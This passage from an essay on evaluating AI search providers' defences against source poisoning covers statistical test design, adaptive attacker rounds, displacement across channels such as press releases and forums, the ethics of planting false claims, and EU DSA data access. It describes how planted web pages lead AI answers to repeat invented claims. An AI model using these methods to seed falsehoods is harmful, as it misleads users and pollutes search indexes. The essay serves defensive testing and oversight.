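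Even with a baseline, the fix may not have caused the change. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes such a case. In September 2025, the organisation easily got AI Overviews about the German government, and several named Olaf Scholz as Chancellor after he had left office. By late October, AI Overviews on politics had become less common in its tests. AlgorithmWatch had joined a complaint to the German regulator that month, but it could not tell whether Google had reacted to the complaint or changed something for another reason.

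Testing a second product on the same days would help narrow down the cause. If both products stop repeating new claims at the same time, the cause may be something they share, such as a search index, or the claims themselves. The comparison product should therefore use a different index where possible. Since providers change their products without notice, two or three comparison products are safer than one.

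### What an outsider can see of exposure

On a live product, the tester sees only the answer and its citations. If the answer cites the planted page, the model was exposed to that page, and in practice the same is true if the answer contains the invented name. But a model can be exposed to a page and use nothing from it, so counting these signs gives only a minimum exposure rate. Zheng and colleagues tested defences outside commercial products because, they argue, final answers alone cannot separate the effects of retrieval, the provider's instructions to the model and hidden filters.

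The minimum is still worth recording, because the same fall in mentions can have different causes. Suppose the mention rate over all runs drops from 45% to 15%. Exposure may have fallen from 90% to 30% while the model still repeated the planted content in half of the exposed runs. An attacker who finds a better-ranked site would then regain the old success rate. Or exposure may have stayed at 90% while the model repeated the content in only a sixth of the exposed runs. A better-ranked site would then gain the attacker very little.

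Scorers must also decide whether an answer asserts the claim or only reports that a business makes it. They should not know which answers predate the fix. A language model can do most of this scoring if people check a sample. Zheng and colleagues compared their scoring model with two human scorers on 150 answers. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.74 between the model and one person, 0.87 between the model and the other, and 0.73 between the two people.

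### How much a hundred claims can show

One corrected answer says almost nothing about the technique behind it. If a technique works 90% of the time, one attempt in ten fails without any fix. More generally, if the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent claims all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes:

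upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent claims, none successful | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Thirty failures in a row are not enough to show that a fix works, because the technique could still succeed nearly one time in ten. At that rate, someone who can cheaply publish a thousand pages would succeed with close to a hundred of them.

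Most fixes will reduce the success rate without bringing it to zero. If 45 of 100 claims succeeded before a fix and 15 of 100 different claims succeeded afterwards, the fall is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.12

The true fall is therefore probably between 18 and 42 points, which is good evidence of a real improvement. With the same percentages but only 20 claims in each period (9 successes, then 3), the interval would run from about 3 to 57 points, and the fix's effect could be anything from trivial to excellent.

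The 15 remaining successes are consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 23%, so a provider that had promised a rate below 5% would have missed its target, even though it cut successes by two thirds.

Adjusting for the comparison product widens the interval again. If successes on that product fell from 40 to 30 over the same period, 10 points of the 30-point fall may have had nothing to do with the fix. That leaves a difference of 20 points, with an interval of about 2 to 38 if the four sets of results are independent. A hundred claims per period is therefore close to the minimum for a convincing test, even when the fix works fairly well.

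### Ten answers about one claim

Because answers vary, the tester should ask each question several times. But asking ten times about each of 30 claims doesn't produce 300 independent tests, because all ten answers about a claim depend on the same page. If the search engine never indexed that page, every answer will omit the claim for that reason, however many times the tester asks.

A standard correction estimates how many independent answers the repeated ones are worth:

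effective number = (claims × repeats) ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × ρ)

ρ measures how alike the answers about one claim are, from 0 (no more alike than answers about different claims) to 1 (always the same). With ρ at 0.6, the 300 answers give about as much information as 47 independent ones. A provider that saw no successes in 300 answers and treated them as independent would report an upper bound of 1% on the success rate. If the answers about each claim always agreed, the correct bound would be 9.5%.

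Claims can also depend on one another. Thirty planted pages on one website may all disappear when Google demotes the site, so a test must either put each page on its own site or count sites instead of pages.

The simplest method is to turn the ten answers about each claim into one score and calculate the interval from those scores. Zheng and colleagues did something similar when they compared defences. They drew questions at random from their set, with repetition allowed, applied the same draw to both defences, and calculated the difference in attack success. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results for C-GEO Guard's reduction ranged from 23.8 to 29.3 points.

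When a provider says it removed a particular false answer, the right test is to ask the same question many times. If the false answer still appears one time in 20, ten tries have a 40% chance of revealing it, and 60 tries have a 95% chance.

### A second attempt, and another channel

These measurements cover only pages designed before the fix. The test also needs an adaptive round, in which a separate team learns which claims failed and gets a fixed budget, perhaps two hours and $50 per claim, to revise them. If the attack success rate climbs from 15% back to 40% within the budget, the fix has delayed attackers by only an afternoon. If it stays at 15%, the fix has held against this team, though a more skilled team might do better. The results should include the hours and dollars spent, because a provider keeps pace when attacks cost more than they earn.

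Displacement is easy to miss in an average. Imagine 25 claims in each of four channels, with these results:

| Channel | Successes before the fix | Successes after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Business websites | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Press releases | 12 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Forum posts | 10 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Video descriptions | 8 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Total | 45 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

The fix almost eliminates successful attacks through business websites, but an attacker who switches to press releases still succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 60% before the fix. The success rate on the best remaining channel better shows what a determined manipulator can do than the total success rate does. Measuring it also takes more claims, since 12 successes out of 25 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 67%.

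A test of this kind shows which channels manipulators could move to, but finding out whether they have done so requires counts of real manipulation in each channel.

### Honest small sites as controls

A product that refused every question about small businesses would pass every test described so far. To detect this, the tester also needs honest pages that resemble the planted ones, as in Zheng and colleagues' paired design. On the live web, these can be the pages of real small businesses whose claims are true but appear nowhere else. For example, a repairer in Port Allard might show the tester the certificate for a prize that no newspaper reported. The tester asks the assistant about these businesses before and after the fix and records how often it names them, warns about them or declines to answer.

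Small losses are hard to detect. If the assistant named 50 of 100 honest businesses before the fix and 40 of another 100 afterwards, the confidence interval for the change would run from a 24-point loss to a 4-point gain. The fix might have done no harm, or it might have removed nearly half of the honest businesses the assistant used to name. A tester would need nearly 400 honest businesses in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point fall. Asking about the same businesses both times reduces that number because each business is compared with itself.

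### When a claim appears and when it goes

The tester should check each claim daily at first and then weekly for about three months, noting when it first appears in an answer and when it stops appearing. One answer without the claim isn't enough to count it as gone, so the rules might require several in a row.

These dates can show an improvement that doesn't appear in a count of successes. If 45% of claims still get into an answer at least once, but last four days instead of 40, users see far fewer false answers. The dates can also mislead if the tester leaves out claims that outlast the test. Suppose four out of ten claims disappear after five days and six are still there when the test ends on day 90. The average for the removed claims is five days, though most claims lasted at least 90. The tester should record those six as "at least 90 days" and report how many there were.

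Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted posts survive moderation or how search results change over time, and they call the stability of these results an open question. A live test could answer that question for the channels it covers.

The tester should repeat the whole test after about six months with new claims on new sites. By then the provider may have replaced the model, and attackers may have learned from the first results. Publicity between rounds doesn't matter much if the second round uses new subjects, but publicity during a round can ruin it, because news coverage of an invented prize gives the model sources besides the planted ones.

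### Planting falsehoods on the live web

Zhang and colleagues ruled out such a test as unethical, partly because planted text could contaminate search indexes and web archives. The argument for running one is that an invented sundial prize in an invented village would mislead hardly anyone, while hundreds of millions of people use products whose protections nobody outside the companies has properly tested.

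That case is reasonable for a few claims, but it gets weaker as the test grows. Two hundred false pages are more likely than one joke about hot dogs to end up in other sites' articles or a future model's training data, and the tester cannot delete those copies. Google's spam policy forbids attempts to manipulate its AI responses, so the test also breaks the rule it is meant to check is enforced, and a tester who sets up dozens of unconnected websites to avoid detection is behaving much like a spammer.

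Some safeguards would limit the harm. An ethics board can review the claims in advance, and testers can restrict the test to sites they control, then replace every page with a correction when it ends. Forums and wikis are a harder case because their members would become experimental subjects without agreeing to it, and volunteers would have to clean up. Testers should study those channels by simulation unless the platform and its moderators consent.

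Using only harmless claims also limits what we can learn from the test. A provider may protect questions about medicines more strictly than questions about sundials, so we can't infer much about medicines from a result on sundials, whether good or bad. A simulation can include dangerous claims, such as those Zhang and colleagues used about a compound that does not exist. But it omits the provider's spam filters, the moderators, the delay before a search engine indexes a page, and the closed products themselves.

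A provider could offer something in between by adding planted pages to a private copy of its index that only test accounts can search, so the public would never see them. Outsiders would choose the claims, and the real ranking system and model would process them. But the provider would control the conditions and know that a test was under way. This test also couldn't measure how quickly moderators or reports from the public get a page taken down.

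### Records that only providers hold

Planting a claim can show whether a technique works, but not how often real users encounter planted claims. The provider's own records could help answer that question if readers know what each record leaves out.

| Record | What it could show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure logs | How many answers drew on a page later found to be planted | Planted pages that nobody has recognised |
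| Removal times | How long planted pages stayed in use after their first exposure | Pages that are still in use |
| Enforcement counts by channel | Whether manipulation seems to be moving, for example from blogs to videos | Whether a rise comes from more manipulation or better detection |
| Errors and appeals | How many honest sites a defence blocked | Owners who never learned of a penalty and so did not appeal |

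To show that manipulation in general has fallen, a provider would have to draw random samples of real answers from before and after the fix and have people check their claims. This takes a lot of work when manipulation is rare. If one answer in 1,000 repeats a planted claim, a sample of 10,000 answers will contain about ten, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 5 and 18 per 10,000. A reliable test of whether the rate had halved would need around 47,000 answers from each period, which is about 7,800 hours of checking per period at ten minutes per answer. Software could reduce the work by selecting more of the suspicious answers for checking, as long as the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

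Outsiders would also have to trust the logs. Researchers who had already planted 100 claims of their own could check the logs for those pages. If the assistant had cited a page but the log showed no exposure to it, the log would be incomplete.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

In Europe, researchers may be able to demand some of these records. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot with that designation. OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT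 Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. The extra duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a conference talk in September, lists Google and Bing as the only other search engines covered. Claude and Perplexity therefore had no such duties at that point. The Commission also designated Reddit on the same day as ChatGPT. That designation may matter nearly as much for source poisoning, because Reddit holds the records of which planted comments its moderators removed and how quickly.

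Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data, as the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data. For internal data, a national regulator must first vet them and their project. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the public route will cover whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That may not be much, since ChatGPT shows most of its answers only to the user who asked.

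The vetted route is well suited to testing a fix. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) allows researchers to use it to assess a company's measures against risks, as well as to study the risks themselves. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), give examples of data that researchers may request, including histories of what individual users saw, results of tests that compare two versions of a feature, logs of changes to moderation systems and archives of moderated content. Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold. A company's commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing a request, but they may justify stricter conditions of access.

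The examples do not mention AI answers, and the law covers only "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. A project on false medical claims would probably qualify more easily than one on barometer repairers. Rules written for ranked lists are also hard to apply to chatbots. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, points out that ChatGPT chooses which sources to fetch, use and cite, but that it is hard to tell from the finished answer which information it prioritized. A useful request would therefore need to cover the pages the model read but did not cite.

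Progress has been slow. Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since late October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, most of them about social media, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The law firm Matheson described the process as at a very early stage and was still waiting for the first binding request from the Irish regulator, which is also responsible for ChatGPT.

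The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a failed application for TikTok data. The team applied on the day the portal opened and waited about 80 working days to learn that it had failed five of seven criteria, including proof of independence from commercial interests. At that pace, someone who applied for ChatGPT data in early January 2027 would hear back in late April. Any dispute with OpenAI over the data would come after that.

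One early application for vetted access does concern AI search. AlgorithmWatch wants to find out how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the organisation is already using vetted access for this study, but AlgorithmWatch's account describes only a request. The study is about lost traffic, so even a full answer would reveal little about planted claims.

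Even if researchers had access to the data, it might be inaccurate. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that Victor Alamercery of the European Commission acknowledged at a meeting in Paris in November 2026 that researchers need to cross-check what platforms supply about themselves. He suggested comparing this information with advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents. For source poisoning, researchers could check the data more directly against pages they had planted themselves.

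The DSA also requires an independent audit every year. Companies choose their own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat notes, but the verdict isn't always favourable. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub's auditor found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. They also find that companies now discuss generative AI throughout their risk assessments, but caution that these documents address only how companies perform against the risks named in the law, not whether they keep users safe. An auditor could confirm that Google has a process for handling AI spam without planting a test claim to see if the process works. ChatGPT has not yet had its first audit under these rules.

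Elsewhere, researchers depend more on what companies choose to share. Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that a UK expert group found significant barriers to accessing social media data, even though researchers have studied social media for much longer than AI search. To make its claims more credible, a provider could publish its removal times and error rates without waiting for a law.

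### Matching the evidence to the claim

The amount of evidence a provider needs depends on what it says it has achieved. The figures for a blocked technique are based on the provider promising that the technique will succeed less than 5% of the time. A test of 100 independent claims can support that promise only if no more than one of them succeeds.

| What the provider says | Least evidence that would support it | Result that would refute it |
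|---|---|---|
| "We removed it" | About 60 answers to the original question, in several wordings and over several days, none of which repeats the claim, and the same result a month later | An answer that still repeats the claim after the announced date |
| "We block this technique" | At most one success among 100 new claims on separate sites, a clear fall from the earlier rate, no similar fall in a comparison product, little recovery in an adaptive round and no serious loss of honest pages | A success rate clearly above 5%, or a return to the earlier rate after a few hours of revision |
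| "Manipulation is down" | Random samples of real answers from before and after, covering every channel, which outsiders have checked and which show a fall too large to be chance | No fall in the sampled rate, or a fall in one channel that a rise in another cancels out |
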